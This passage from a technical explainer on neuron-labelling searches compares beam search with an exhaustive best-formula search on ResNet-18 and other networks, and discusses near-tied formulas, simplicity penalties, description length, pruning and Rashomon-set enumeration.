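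On the ResNet-18 neurons where the searches disagreed, the mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the best-formula search. Averaged over all neurons, including the 91% on which the searches agreed, the improvement is about 0.0004. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.077 and 0.083 for ResNet-18, with 8% of formulas differing, so relying on the last digit would be unwise. It also reported 0.045 and 0.047 for AlexNet and 0.039 and 0.041 for DenseNet-161.

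An average gain of 0.004 could come from many small improvements or a few large ones. The paper lets readers check which, because it prints the first nine pairs of differing formulas for each network rather than selecting pairs for effect. For ResNet-18, two pairs have equal scores and three differ by 0.0001 to 0.0004. The other four differ by 0.003 to 0.013 and account for nearly all of the average gain.

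### Four neurons in ResNet-18

These four neurons cover the range from a clear win for the best-formula search to an exact tie:

| Neuron | Best-formula search | IoU | Beam search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 | (balcony interior OR indoor control tower) OR home dinette | 0.0875 |
| 45 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 |
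| 70 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 | (bed OR ball pit) OR pillow | 0.0610 |
| 91 | (pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent | 0.0611 | (pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky | 0.0611 |

For neuron 30, the best formula scores 14% higher than the one from beam search, so the two are not nearly tied. They also describe the neuron differently. The beam-search formula lists three kinds of scene, one of which is an indoor control tower. According to the best formula, the neuron responds to tables in dining rooms and to balcony interiors.

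Beam search must have dropped "table AND dining room" after two concepts. If it had kept that formula, it would have tried adding "OR balcony interior" in the next round and found the best formula, which scores 0.1001. At least five other two-concept formulas must therefore have scored as well or better and filled the beam. A wider beam might have kept "table AND dining room". La Rosa and Gilpin observe that the formulas beam search misses often contain AND or AND NOT. This example fits that pattern, because "table AND dining room" covers only part of what the neuron responds to and scores well only with the third concept added.

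The same reasoning shows that, for neuron 45, the ranking of two near-tied exclusions depends on whether the formulas include "roof". Beam search must have dropped "house AND NOT outdoor garage" after two concepts, or it would have found the better formula. It kept "house AND NOT manufactured home", so the manufactured-home version scored at least as well at that point. When each is joined to "roof", the garage version scores 0.0001 higher.

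The lead is also tiny when counted in locations. At a score of 0.1633, a change of 0.0001 corresponds to roughly one hit in 1,600. The best-formula search found the higher score, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about whether garages or manufactured homes matter to the neuron. Both formulas support the claim that the neuron responds to houses and roofs.

Neuron 70 has an equally small gap, and its best formula mentions colour while beam search's does not. If beam search built its formula in the printed order, it had "bed OR ball pit" after two concepts and must also have tried "(bed OR ball pit) AND NOT brown". That formula can't have scored higher than the one with pillows, which beam search returned. So excluding brown gives a higher score only when the exclusion applies to beds but not ball pits, and the difference is then only 0.0001. This is weak evidence that the neuron is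 sensitive to colour.

The two formulas for neuron 91 are data-equivalent, so no search that relies on IoU could rank one above the other. In the published pseudocode, a new formula replaces the current best only if its score is strictly higher, so if two formulas tie for first place, the search returns whichever it scores first. In all four equal-scoring pairs that La Rosa and Gilpin print, including the one for the ball-pit neuron, the best-formula search returned the version with the narrower exclusion. That version is arguably easier to defend, since it excludes only things the data could test. But the proof covers only the score, so it doesn't guarantee that the search will always return the narrower version.

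### Near-ties across the printed examples

If a near-tie is a pair of formulas whose scores differ by at most 1% of the higher score, five of the nine printed pairs for ResNet-18 are near-ties, compared with one pair for DenseNet-161 and none for AlexNet. In a typical AlexNet pair, beam search found "(floor AND yellow) OR ballroom", which scores 0.0426, while the search guaranteed to find the best formula found "(yellow OR airport terminal) AND floor", which scores 0.0525.

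So the network on which the searches disagree least often has the most near-ties among its disagreements. Nine pairs per network is a small sample, but a plausible reason is that where beam search usually works well, its remaining failures may tend to be narrow. If so, the high rates of disagreement for AlexNet and DenseNet-161 are mostly evidence about beam search, and 23% and 39% don't measure the share of neurons with tied formulas.

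These counts don't test the prediction that weakly aligned neurons have the most near-ties, though they may seem to conflict with it because the AlexNet formulas mostly have low scores. The prediction is about how many formulas score close to the best one, and beam search may not return one of those formulas.

### Formulas that neither search returned

The experiment compares one formula from each search, so it can reveal a near-tie only if the two searches return different formulas from that near-tie. They returned the same formula for 91% of the neurons in ResNet-18, but the comparison would not show whether another formula scored only 0.0001 lower. A large gap between the two returned formulas does not rule out a near-tie either. For neuron 30, any number of formulas could score between 0.0875 and 0.1001, and some could be very close to the top score.

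The search could in principle use the same bounds to find these formulas. To list everything within 0.0005 of the best score, it would discard a candidate only when its upper bound fell more than 0.0005 below the threshold, and it would keep every qualifying formula instead of only the first one with the highest score. This would take longer, especially for weakly aligned neurons, where candidates are already hard to discard. La Rosa and Gilpin haven't published a count of these formulas.

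"Best" here also means only the highest score on the images used in the search. Both searches choose a formula and report its score on the same Broden images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra 0.0126 for neuron 30 would remain on new photographs. A more thorough search could even overfit more, because it has more opportunities to find accidental matches.

La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that finding the highest-scoring formula may not establish what a neuron does. They write that several formulas may have exactly the same IoU, or similar scores "despite being significantly different in terms of the concepts involved". They suggest that such a neuron may have several parallel roles, which a single short formula can't capture. The comparison of the two searches doesn't test this interpretation. The formulas for neuron 45 could instead be tied because garages and manufactured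 homes make very little difference to the score.

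## Preferring shorter or simpler formulas

When two formulas score almost the same, it is natural to choose the simpler one. For neuron 45, where either "outdoor garage" or "manufactured home" could fill one place in the formula, that might mean reporting "house OR roof" and leaving both out. A search that prefers simpler formulas needs a definition of simplicity and a limit on how much lower a simpler formula's IoU can be.

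### How scores change with length

Longer formulas score higher on average. In Mu and Andreas's scene classifier, mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and further concepts added less. In their language model, scores were still rising past thirty concepts.

Some of this rise is inevitable. The formulas of up to ten concepts include all the formulas of up to nine, so allowing a tenth concept can't lower the best score. The best score would rise even for a neuron unrelated to every concept in the vocabulary, because a larger set of formulas contains more accidental matches.

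Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, measured the first few steps of the curve. They ran the compositional search on the same layer of ResNet-18 and also scored the resulting formulas by AUC, which compares whole images. The AUC is the probability that the neuron's average activation is higher on a random image where the formula holds than on a random image where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

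| Maximum length | Mean IoU | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0581 | 0.8367 |
| 2 | 0.0756 | 0.8310 |
| 3 | 0.0849 | 0.8184 |

The second concept in a formula adds 0.0175 to the mean IoU, and the third adds 0.0093. If Mu and Andreas's mean IoU of 0.099 for ten-concept formulas is comparable, the next seven concepts add only about 0.002 each.

Meanwhile, the AUC falls slightly. It also fell in the final features of DenseNet-161, though in two other layers it rose a little or hardly changed. IoU is computed from only a neuron's highest activations and AUC from its average activation over each image, so one can rise while the other falls. Still, the added concepts don't improve the description by every measure.

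The most useful length may also depend on what the formulas are for. Mu and Andreas compared each neuron's IoU with its network's accuracy on the inputs where the neuron fired. In the scene classifier, accuracy rose with IoU (a correlation of 0.31 at ten concepts), and the correlation grew as the formulas got longer. In the language model, accuracy fell as IoU rose (−0.60 at three concepts), and the correlation was strongest for short formulas. Short formulas are good at finding neurons that follow short rules, and Mu and Andreas think that the high-scoring language neurons follow crude rules about words, such as responding to "nobody" in the hypothesis.

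### Limits and penalties

The usual way to control length is a hard limit. A limit of three concepts rules out a fourth, however much it would improve the score, but doesn't penalize a third that improves it by only 0.0001. La Rosa and Gilpin justify short limits mainly by arguing that long explanations "would not aid user understanding". Their guaranteed search also needs a limit, because without one its upper bounds would approach 1 and it couldn't discard anything. Beam search is less constrained. With their bounds, its average time per neuron on ADE20K rose only from 0.19 minutes at three concepts to 0.42 at twenty.

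A penalty instead makes each added concept pay for itself. If a formula has $k$ concepts, one can subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each concept after the first, or multiply the score by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$\mathrm{IoU} - \lambda(k-1) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma^{\,k-1}\,\mathrm{IoU}$$

Mu and Andreas describe only a hard limit on formula length in their paper. Bykov and colleagues do the same for their method, INVERT, which searches for the formula with the highest AUC.

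Neuron 483, the detector of non-blue water, shows how sensitive the result is to the size of the penalty. These are its scores with three different factors, with the highest in each column in bold:

| Formula | IoU | $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma = 0.935$ | $\gamma = 0.93$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.14 | 0.1400 | 0.1400 | **0.1400** |
| water OR river | 0.15 | 0.1425 | **0.1403** | 0.1395 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | **0.16** | **0.1444** | 0.1399 | 0.1384 |

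The full formula wins if the factor is above 0.9375, and "water" wins if it is below 0.9333. Between those values, "water OR river" wins. Nobody has given a reason to use 0.95 instead of 0.93, but the choice determines whether the description of this neuron includes blue.

These thresholds are also imprecise, because the published scores have only two decimals. The score for "water" could be between 0.135 and 0.145 and the full formula's between 0.155 and 0.165, so the factor at which they tie could be anywhere from about 0.90 to 0.97. If the full formula's score is instead 0.13, as it is elsewhere in Mu and Andreas's paper, it is below that of "water" even without a penalty.

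The switch is even sharper with subtraction. Each added concept raises this neuron's score by 0.01, so the full formula wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.01 and "water" wins if it is above. At exactly 0.01 all three formulas tie, so a penalty meant to settle near-ties can also create a tie.

The two kinds of penalty treat weakly aligned neurons differently. Subtracting 0.005 removes 3% of a score of 0.16 but half of a score of 0.01. Multiplying by 0.95 means that a new concept must raise the score by at least 5.3%, whatever the score is. In ResNet-18, the second and third concepts raise the score by an average of 30% and 12%, well above this threshold. The fourth to tenth raise it by only about 2% each, so most of them would probably fall below it.

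A penalty can give a clear answer when a longer formula scores much higher. For neuron 106, which responds to sports fields, "bullring" alone scores 0.05, a three-concept formula 0.12 and a ten-concept formula 0.17. The three-concept formula beats "bullring" with any factor above about 0.65, so hardly any plausible penalty would restore the misleading label. The choice between three concepts and ten is much closer, since the shorter formula wins by 0.108 to 0.107 with a factor of 0.95 but loses with 0.96.

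One can also see what a penalty changes by adding it to the rule for OR. If a formula has $I$ hits and an IoU of $J$, a term with $i$ new hits and $e$ new extras now improves the penalised score only if

$$i > \frac{J}{\gamma}\,e + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,I$$

The last part is a new requirement that even a term with no extras must add a minimum number of hits, which is 5.3% of the formula's existing hits when the factor is 0.95. This blocks terms that fit only a few photographs. Rare scene labels are especially likely to enter formulas by fitting so few.

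INVERT guards against narrow formulas more directly, by requiring each formula to cover at least a share $\alpha$ of the dataset. Bykov and colleagues tested this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 in each class. At $\alpha = 0.002$ a formula must cover at least 100 photographs, so it needs either two classes joined by OR or a broader category, such as a group of related animals. Raising the minimum gave broader formulas with lower AUC, which they call a tradeoff between simplicity and precision. Allowing more concepts in a formula recovered some of the lost AUC, so preferring broad formulas can conflict with preferring short ones.

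A factor chosen for IoU also can't be carried over to another score. On the ResNet-18 layer in the earlier table, INVERT's own formulas had a mean AUC of 0.9972 with two concepts and 0.9977 with three. With a factor of 0.95, a third concept would have to raise the AUC by 5.3%, which is impossible from an average of 0.9972 because the AUC can't exceed 1.

### Measuring complexity in bits

It would be better to derive the penalty for each concept in a formula than to pick it. Suppose someone has the probe images and the concept masks but not the network, and we want to send them a neuron's mask in as few bits as possible. We can use a two-part code, sending a formula first and then the corrections needed to recover the exact mask. A longer formula takes more bits to send but may need fewer corrections, and the best formula gives the shortest total message.

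The preference for shorter formulas rests on the principle of minimum description length, which *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) traces to Solomonoff in 1964 and Rissanen in 1978. The principle balances a model's fit to the data against its complexity, so that the model doesn't memorise accidental patterns. The 2025 paper uses it to train networks and compares it with the standard penalties on the size of the weights. Only minimum description length consistently preserved or compressed perfect solutions in those experiments, while the other penalties pushed networks away from them. This suggests that the choice of complexity measure can matter a great deal, but formulas for neurons are far from perfect solutions, so the result may not carry over.

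Naming one of 1,198 concepts takes $\log_2 1{,}198 \approx 10.2$ bits, and choosing among three connectives takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$. Each concept after the first therefore adds about 11.8 bits, and a three-concept formula takes about 34.

The cost of the corrections depends on how well the formula predicts the neuron. Suppose the formula holds at $n_1$ locations, and the neuron fires at a share $p_1$ of them. The formula fails at the other $n_0$ locations, and the neuron fires at a share $p_0$ of those. If every location is independent of the others, the mask takes about

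$$n_1 H(p_1) + n_0 H(p_0) \quad\text{bits, where}\quad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

(The two shares also have to be sent, but this costs about the same for every formula.)

The earlier worked example extended formula A in three ways, each giving an IoU of exactly 1/15. The neuron fired on 1,000 of 200,000 pixels (0.5%). On those pixels, adding "OR B" shortens the description of the mask by 58 bits, "OR C" by 43 and "AND NOT D" by about 18. Each reduction exceeds the 11.8 bits needed to encode the extension, so all three are worth adding, and "OR B" is the best.

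So the code breaks the IoU tie by measuring fit differently, not by favoring simpler formulas, since the three extensions take the same number of bits to encode.

The calculation also assumes that pixels are independent, and they are far from it. If one pixel shows water, its neighbours usually do too. The last layer of ResNet-18 produces only a 7 by 7 grid for each image, so if the masks are 112 by 112 pixels, 49 activations are stretched over 12,544 pixels and each counts about 256 times. A crude correction is to divide the savings by the number of pixels that really amount to one observation. This table does so for a set of 10,000 images with the same proportions as the worked example:

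| What counts as one observation | Bits saved by OR B | By OR C | By AND NOT D | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 36,000 | 27,000 | 12,000 | 11.8 |
| Grid cell | 141 | 104 | 45 | 11.8 |
| Image | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 11.8 |

If pixels are independent, B saves about 3,000 times as many bits as it adds. The preference for simpler formulas then has almost no effect, and the code would accept almost any concept with a slight connection to the neuron. If each image counts as one observation, none of the three extensions saves as many bits as it adds. The right unit of observation is probably larger than a grid cell and smaller than an image, since cells in the same photograph are related but not identical. A code that modelled these relationships could find it.

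### Prior probabilities for formulas

A simplicity prior does the same job in the language of probability. Before looking at the neuron, one gives every formula a probability, with higher values for simpler formulas. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the neuron's mask if the formula is right:

$$P(L \mid \text{mask}) \propto P(L)\,P(\text{mask} \mid L)$$

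Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a formula that takes $b$ bits to encode has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-b}$, the most probable formula also has the shortest two-part message. The Bayesian version therefore has the same problem with neighbouring pixels.

Multiplying IoU by $\gamma^{k-1}$ has the same form as multiplying a likelihood by a prior in Bayes' rule, but IoU isn't a probability and behaves differently as data accumulate. If new images double the evidence for a third concept, the log-likelihood in its favour doubles and can overcome the prior. The IoU stays about the same, so a fixed factor that rejects the concept on 1,000 images will still reject it on a million. Choosing the factor means judging how large an effect must be to be worth mentioning, which is reasonable but doesn't measure how likely the effect is to be real.

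The prior probabilities can come from a grammar, a set of random choices that builds up a formula. At each step the grammar either stops or adds another connective and concept, so longer formulas have lower probabilities. Goodman and colleagues described such a prior in 2008, in a model of how people learn rules for categories. Their grammar averages over many possible values for the probability of each choice instead of fixing one in advance, so formulas built by repeating the same choice become more probable.

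For neurons, this would favour formulas that repeat a connective. If we start with no preference among the three connectives, two ORs have probability $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$, and AND NOT followed by OR has probability $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$. The formula "(bed OR ball pit) OR pillow" for neuron 70 would start with twice the probability of "(bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit", an advantage of one bit.

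The likelihood needs as much care as the prior. The simplest choice treats every wrong location as an equally improbable exception, so the best-fitting formula is the one with the fewest errors. A OR B marks 800 extra pixels and misses 880 of the neuron's 1,000, which makes 1,680 errors, while a formula that marks nothing has 1,000. Any prior that favours short formulas would increase the empty formula's advantage. The two-part code above avoids this by allowing different firing rates inside and outside the formula.

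### The Occam bound

The Occam bound, a result from learning theory, gives a different reason to prefer a small set of formulas. It limits how far luck can inflate a score when a search tries many formulas. Blumer and colleagues proved the original version in 1987 for rules that fit their data perfectly, and a similar argument covers imperfect rules.

Suppose each formula has an average score over $m$ independent examples, and the score on every example lies between 0 and 1. If there are $M$ formulas, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, none of their averages differs from its true value by more than

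$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound grows with the number of formulas as follows:

| Formulas considered | $M$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| One formula, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.014 |
| All single concepts | 1,198 | 0.023 |
| All formulas of up to three concepts | $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.037 |
| All formulas of up to ten concepts | $1.2 \times 10^{35}$ | 0.065 |

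The number of formulas enters only through its logarithm, so a search through 15 billion formulas has a margin of error less than twice as large as a search through 1,198. Even so, the margins are enormous compared with a lead of 0.0001. (They are worst-case figures for all the formulas at once. Comparing two particular formulas chosen in advance would need far less data, especially if they agree on most images.)

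The bound doesn't apply directly to IoU, which isn't an average of separate scores. There is a way around this. To ask whether a formula's IoU exceeds some value $t$, one can compute the following quantity for each image and add up the results:

$$\text{hits} - t \times \text{union}$$

The total is positive exactly when the IoU is above $t$. This quantity has a range of 1 when divided by the number of pixels per image, so the bound applies to its average if the images are independent.

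But the resulting error margin of 0.037 is useless here. The neuron fires at only 0.5% of locations, so the average share of an image that consists of hits can't exceed 0.005, and the margin is more than seven times that. Bounds that account for how little the scores vary would be tighter, but the evidence about a rare concept would still come from very few images. Rescoring a formula on images that the search didn't use avoids most of these difficulties.

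### Ties between formulas of equal length

Length penalties can't resolve most of the near-ties described so far. La Rosa and Gilpin's formulas for neurons 45, 70 and 91 each have three concepts, so any penalty on length reduces both scores in a pair equally. The same happens with A OR B and A OR C in the worked example. Both score higher than A alone with a factor of 0.95 and lower with 0.93, but the penalty doesn't put either one ahead of the other.

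This is partly because the searches can nearly always raise IoU by adding another concept. Both therefore tend to return formulas with the maximum of three concepts, so comparing their results reveals ties at that length. Ties between a nine-concept formula and its ten-concept extension are probably common too, because the later concepts add so little, and a length penalty would break those ties.

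A penalty can also help with an equal-length tie by replacing both formulas with a shorter one. With a factor of 0.95, "house OR roof" would beat both formulas for neuron 45 if its IoU is above about 0.155, and "bed OR ball pit" would beat both formulas for neuron 70 if its IoU is above about 0.058. La Rosa and Gilpin don't print these scores, but anyone who reruns the search could easily compute them. Choosing the shorter formula would avoid a claim about garages or pillows that is based on a lead of 0.0001.

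Choosing between the longer formulas requires a criterion other than length. One option is to give common concepts shorter codes, as efficient codes do. In Broden, each colour has about 59,000 example images and each scene label has an average of 38, so a code based on these frequencies would make a typical colour about 10.6 bits shorter than a typical scene label. For neuron 70, this would favour excluding brown if brown is more common than pillows in the dataset, while the preference for repeated connectives favours pillows by one bit. The two rules would then disagree, though both are sensible definitions of simplicity. Neither rule helps much for neuron 45, because the formulas have the same connectives and both of the competing concepts are scene labels. A frequency-based code would choose whichever label had more photographs in the dataset, regardless of how the neuron behaves.

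Other pairs leave a prior over concepts nothing to work with. In La Rosa and Gilpin's results, the two formulas contained the same concepts in 23% of the disagreements for ResNet-18 and 27% of those for DenseNet-161. The two formulas for neuron 91 even have the same connectives:

- (pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent
- (pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky

A preference about structure could still separate the two formulas, but each is simpler in a different notation, and nothing about the neuron gives us a reason to choose one notation over the other. Disjunctive normal form, a standard notation, allows only groups of ANDs joined by OR, and Goodman and colleagues' grammar generates rules in this form. The first formula already fits, with three concepts. The second becomes "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR (tent AND NOT sky)", which takes four, counting repeats. In the opposite notation, with groups of ORs joined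 by AND, the second formula takes three concepts and the first becomes "(pasture OR tent) AND (tent OR NOT sky)", which takes four.

The first formula is still easier to defend because its exclusion is narrower. But this is a reason to prefer claims supported by evidence, and it would apply equally if the formula were longer.

### Whether simplicity is evidence

The Occam bound depends only on the number of formulas and on fixing the list before seeing the data, so it doesn't show that simpler formulas are more likely to be true. A list of 1,198 long, complicated formulas chosen in advance would get the same margin of 0.023 as the 1,198 single concepts. Short formulas have an advantage because there are few of them, so they offer few chances for an accidental match. This is a good reason to trust a short formula's score more, but not to think that the neuron follows a short rule.

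A stronger argument would need evidence that neurons tend to follow rules that are short when written with the probe dataset's concepts. This may be true of the language neurons that respond to single words. It is less plausible for vision, where Mu and Andreas found many polysemantic neurons. A formula's length also depends on which concepts have labels. Describing the neuron that responds to vertical rails takes three unrelated nouns in Broden, but would take only one if Broden had a label for rails.

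Bykov and colleagues give an example in which the shortest possible formula was misleading. Some ImageNet classes contain many photographs with Chinese watermarks, and networks trained on them can learn to rely on the watermarks. INVERT labelled one neuron "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the dataset, giving each group its own label. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Both labels have one concept, so a length penalty could not have favoured the correct one. A prior that favoured concepts with many examples would not have helped either, because ImageNet has 50 validation images of African chameleons, the same as the number added with Chinese text.

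## Removing redundant terms and reporting several formulas

When a preference for simplicity can't settle a tie, one option is to remove the terms that have little or no effect in each formula, which may leave two formulas identical. The other is to report several formulas together instead of choosing one.

### A pruning procedure

Pruning means removing terms that hardly affect a formula's mask or score. For a list of high-scoring formulas, a full procedure has five steps:

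1. Write each formula in a standard order, for example with the concepts alphabetical wherever their order makes no difference.
2. Merge formulas that are logically equivalent. Three concepts can be present or absent in eight combinations, and two formulas are equivalent if they agree on all eight. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, which a program can still check quickly.
3. Merge formulas that are data-equivalent, by comparing their masks.
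4. Delete each term of each remaining formula in turn and rescore what is left.
5. If the smallest loss is below a stated limit, make that deletion permanent and return to step 4.

The procedure has to delete terms one at a time because the loss from deleting one depends on which others remain. In the earlier example, "A OR B OR C" scores 0.0702. Deleting either B or C lowers the score to 0.0667, a loss of 5%, and deleting both lowers it to 0.0625, a loss of 11%. With a limit of 7%, the procedure should therefore delete one and keep the other. The effect is stronger when two concepts mark almost the same places, since deleting either barely lowers the score but deleting both may lower it a lot.

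The procedure should also measure each loss against the original score. Once C is gone, deleting B lowers the score from 0.0667 to 0.0625, a drop of only 6.3%. A program that compared each score with the previous one would accept this deletion too, leaving A alone with a score 11% below the original.

Pruning with a limit on the loss resembles using a length penalty but has a narrower effect. A search with a penalty can return any short formula, while pruning can only return formulas contained in the one it starts from. Pruning the best three-concept formula can therefore miss the best two-concept formula, which may include a concept that the longer one lacks.

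### What existing searches already remove

La Rosa and Gilpin's program carries out parts of the first three steps during the search, mainly to save time. It numbers the concepts so that those joined by repeated uses of one connective appear in a standard order. It also rewrites candidates using the distributive rules of logic and keeps the version with the lowest upper bound on its score. Equivalent formulas have the same score, but their estimated bounds can differ, and a tighter bound lets the search discard a poor candidate sooner.

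These rules depend only on logic, but the zero score for "A AND NOT B" depends on the data, because it applies when A and B never overlap in the dataset. The formula then marks the same places as A, so the search loses nothing by ignoring it, since A remains a candidate.

But this rule treats everything to the left of AND NOT as a whole. If an exclusion affects one part of the formula and not another, the rule doesn't apply, and the exclusion can end up in the result.

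### The ball-pit neuron

Beam search's formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" has this problem. The probe data include flowers in dining rooms, so "ball pit OR flower" overlaps with "dining room" and the zero-score rule doesn't apply. But no ball pit in the data is in a dining room, so the exclusion has no effect on ball pits.

Pruning can find the redundant part if the program first attaches the exclusion to each concept separately, as in the proof of data-equivalence. Only the exclusion attached to "ball pit" can then be deleted without changing the formula's value at any location in the probe data. Deleting it gives "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", the formula that the guaranteed search returned.

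The pruned formula contains only the exclusion that can be checked against the data. La Rosa and Gilpin count this as an improvement in faithfulness, and pruning neither lengthens the formula nor lowers its score.

The pruned formula is true of any ball pit, so taken literally it implies that the neuron would fire at one in a dining room, which nobody has tested either. It would be more accurate to report the pruned formula with a note that the data contain no ball pits in dining rooms.

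### Terms that matter outside the probe data

Pruning treats a term as unnecessary if removing it doesn't change the formula's output on the probe data. For example, if the probe data contain no ball pits in dining rooms, pruning can delete a term that excludes dining rooms from a formula for ball pits. If the neuron doesn't activate for ball pits in dining rooms, the exclusion was correct, and the pruned formula will wrongly predict activation on such images.

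The same can happen to a term that the data test only rarely. In the worked example, "AND NOT D" removes 4 hits and 160 extras from formula A. Deleting it lowers the score from 0.0667 to 0.0625, a loss of 6.3%. Suppose another dataset is ten times as large but contains no more of D. Formula A then has 1,000 hits and a union of 16,000, and "A AND NOT D" scores 996/15,840, or 0.0629. Deleting the term now lowers the score by only 0.6%. A 1% limit on the loss would keep the term on the small dataset and remove it on the large one, although the neuron responds to D in the same way in both.

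The loss therefore depends on how common a concept is in the probe data as well as on what the neuron does. This matters most to people who use formulas to predict how a network will behave on unusual inputs. For example, a limit of 7% would probably have removed "AND NOT blue" from neuron 483's formula, the term that gave Mu and Andreas the idea for their swimming-hole experiment.

A list of the removed terms would preserve such leads. It should separate terms that were never tested in the data, which need a new image to test them, from terms that were tested and made little difference, which already have some evidence against them.

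### Returning every formula within a threshold

Pruning can't merge formulas with different masks, such as the two for neuron 45. For neurons with several good formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin suggest, among other things, returning all the solutions within a given threshold of the best.

They don't describe a search that does this, but the change to their own search mentioned in the comparison with beam search should be enough. (This is an inference from their algorithm and not something they tested.) If $t$ is the highest score that some formula is already sure to reach and $m$ is the margin that defines a near-tie, the search would discard a candidate only when

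$$\text{upper bound} < t - m$$

The search can't miss a near-tied formula this way. The best formula's score, $s$, is at least $t$, so any formula within $m$ of the best scores at least $t - m$. Every partial formula that leads to it has an upper bound at least that high, so the search keeps them all. At the end, the program would remove any formula that scored below $s - m$.

The price is a longer search. In the earlier example with four starting concepts, a margin of 0.05 would lower the cut-off from 0.65 to 0.60, so the search would have to keep concept D, with its upper bound of 0.62, and the roughly 12.9 million formulas that start with it. (A margin of 0.05 is far too wide for real neurons, but with realistic margins the search would still keep more candidates than it does now.)

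It would also have to score more formulas exactly. Plain beam search took about 0.11 seconds to score each formula on ResNet-18. At that rate, scoring a million formulas exactly would take about 30 hours per neuron.

### Lessons from near-optimal decision trees and rule sets

Researchers working on interpretable classifiers have already built searches like this. They call the set of all nearly optimal models a Rashomon set, after the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many different models explain the same data about equally well. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, listed every near-optimal decision tree for several real datasets. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions, and they scored each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf.

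Xin and colleagues' program, TreeFARMS, runs an existing optimal-tree search twice. The first run finds the best score. The program then sets a fixed threshold, such as 10% worse than that score, and the second run discards a partial tree only if no completion of it could meet the threshold. Xin and colleagues also had to switch off two of the original search's shortcuts, which were safe for finding the best tree but could remove near-optimal ones.

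A threshold search for neurons would need the same check. Numbering the concepts is safe because it removes only duplicates. Skipping every OR with a concept that has no hits would be safe when looking for the best formula, since such a term can only lower the score. But it could miss near-tied formulas in which the term adds very few extras.

Sampling is a poor substitute for a complete search. On one benchmark dataset, Xin and colleagues' complete search found about $10^8$ near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees from a probability distribution found 488 distinct trees, and methods that fit trees to many subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods were not near-optimal. By analogy, running beam search several times with different settings may find some ties, but it would give little indication of how many there are.

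A Rashomon set can also be too large to store. For COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, there were $10^{12}$ trees within 15% of the best score under one setting of the penalty. Only about 6.6 billion neuron formulas of up to three concepts are logically distinct, so a set of them can't be that large, but even a few thousand are more than anyone will read.

Rule sets are closer to neuron formulas. A rule set is an OR of ANDs. Each rule is a group of conditions joined by AND, and the set predicts "yes" if any of its rules holds. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, list all near-optimal rule sets with a search that, like La Rosa and Gilpin's, numbers the rules and adds them only in order. Adding a rule can only make more predictions positive, so it never removes a false positive. This gives the search a simple bound,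 and it can drop a partial rule set as soon as the set has too many false positives. Neuron formulas don't have this property because AND and AND NOT can remove false positives later, which is partly why their bounds are so loose.

The problem is still hard in general, and a full list contains a lot of redundancy. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore offer a way to estimate the size of the set without listing it. Their program draws random conditions such as "the rule set contains an odd number of these rules". Each condition splits the possible rule sets in two, so ten conditions create 1,024 cells. The program lists the near-optimal rule sets in one cell and multiplies their number by the number of cells. If it found 60, the estimate would be about 61,000. It repeats this with new conditions and takes the median. Such estimates could help test whether weakly aligned neurons have the most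 near-ties, but someone would first have to adapt the conditions to formulas with several connectives.

A similar method exists for rule lists, in which the first matching rule decides the prediction. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) finds all the near-optimal rule lists up to a fixed length, the same kind of limit that neuron searches use.

Xin and colleagues also prove that a long enough list of near-optimal trees by accuracy includes all the near-optimal trees by F1, which ranks formulas in the same order as IoU. A search for neurons still has to use IoU directly, because the accuracy list would be too long. A formula with an IoU of 0.16 can be wrong at up to 2.6% of all locations, so the list would have to include every formula with at most that many errors. Even an empty formula is wrong at only 0.5%, so nearly every combination of uncommon concepts would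 qualify.

### Keeping the set from filling with near-copies

A complete threshold set would contain many formulas that differ only in an unimportant term. If "house OR roof" is within the margin for neuron 45, then so is "(house OR roof) AND NOT X" for every concept X that overlaps houses and roofs in only a few places. With 1,198 concepts, one short formula could have hundreds of these extensions. The zero-score rule removes an exclusion that overlaps nowhere but keeps one that overlaps at a single pixel.

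Both Rashomon searches above penalize complexity in their scores, which makes such extensions rank lower. Pruning each formula in the set and merging the results would remove the extensions more directly.

A search can also return a fixed number of formulas instead of everything within a margin. *What makes my queries slow?* (2021), a study of database queries, describes a search that keeps the top $k$ descriptions and drops a branch once the upper bound on its scores falls below the lowest of the $k$ scores. This makes the number of results predictable, but near-copies of one formula could fill all $k$ places.

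That study belongs to subgroup discovery, a field that looks for short descriptions of the parts of a dataset where some outcome is unusual. Beam search is arguably the field's most common method, according to *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021). Near-copies are a familiar problem in the field, and *Anytime Discovery of a Diverse Set of Patterns* (2016) found that beam search returned more redundant results than Monte Carlo tree search, which also tries less promising branches at random.

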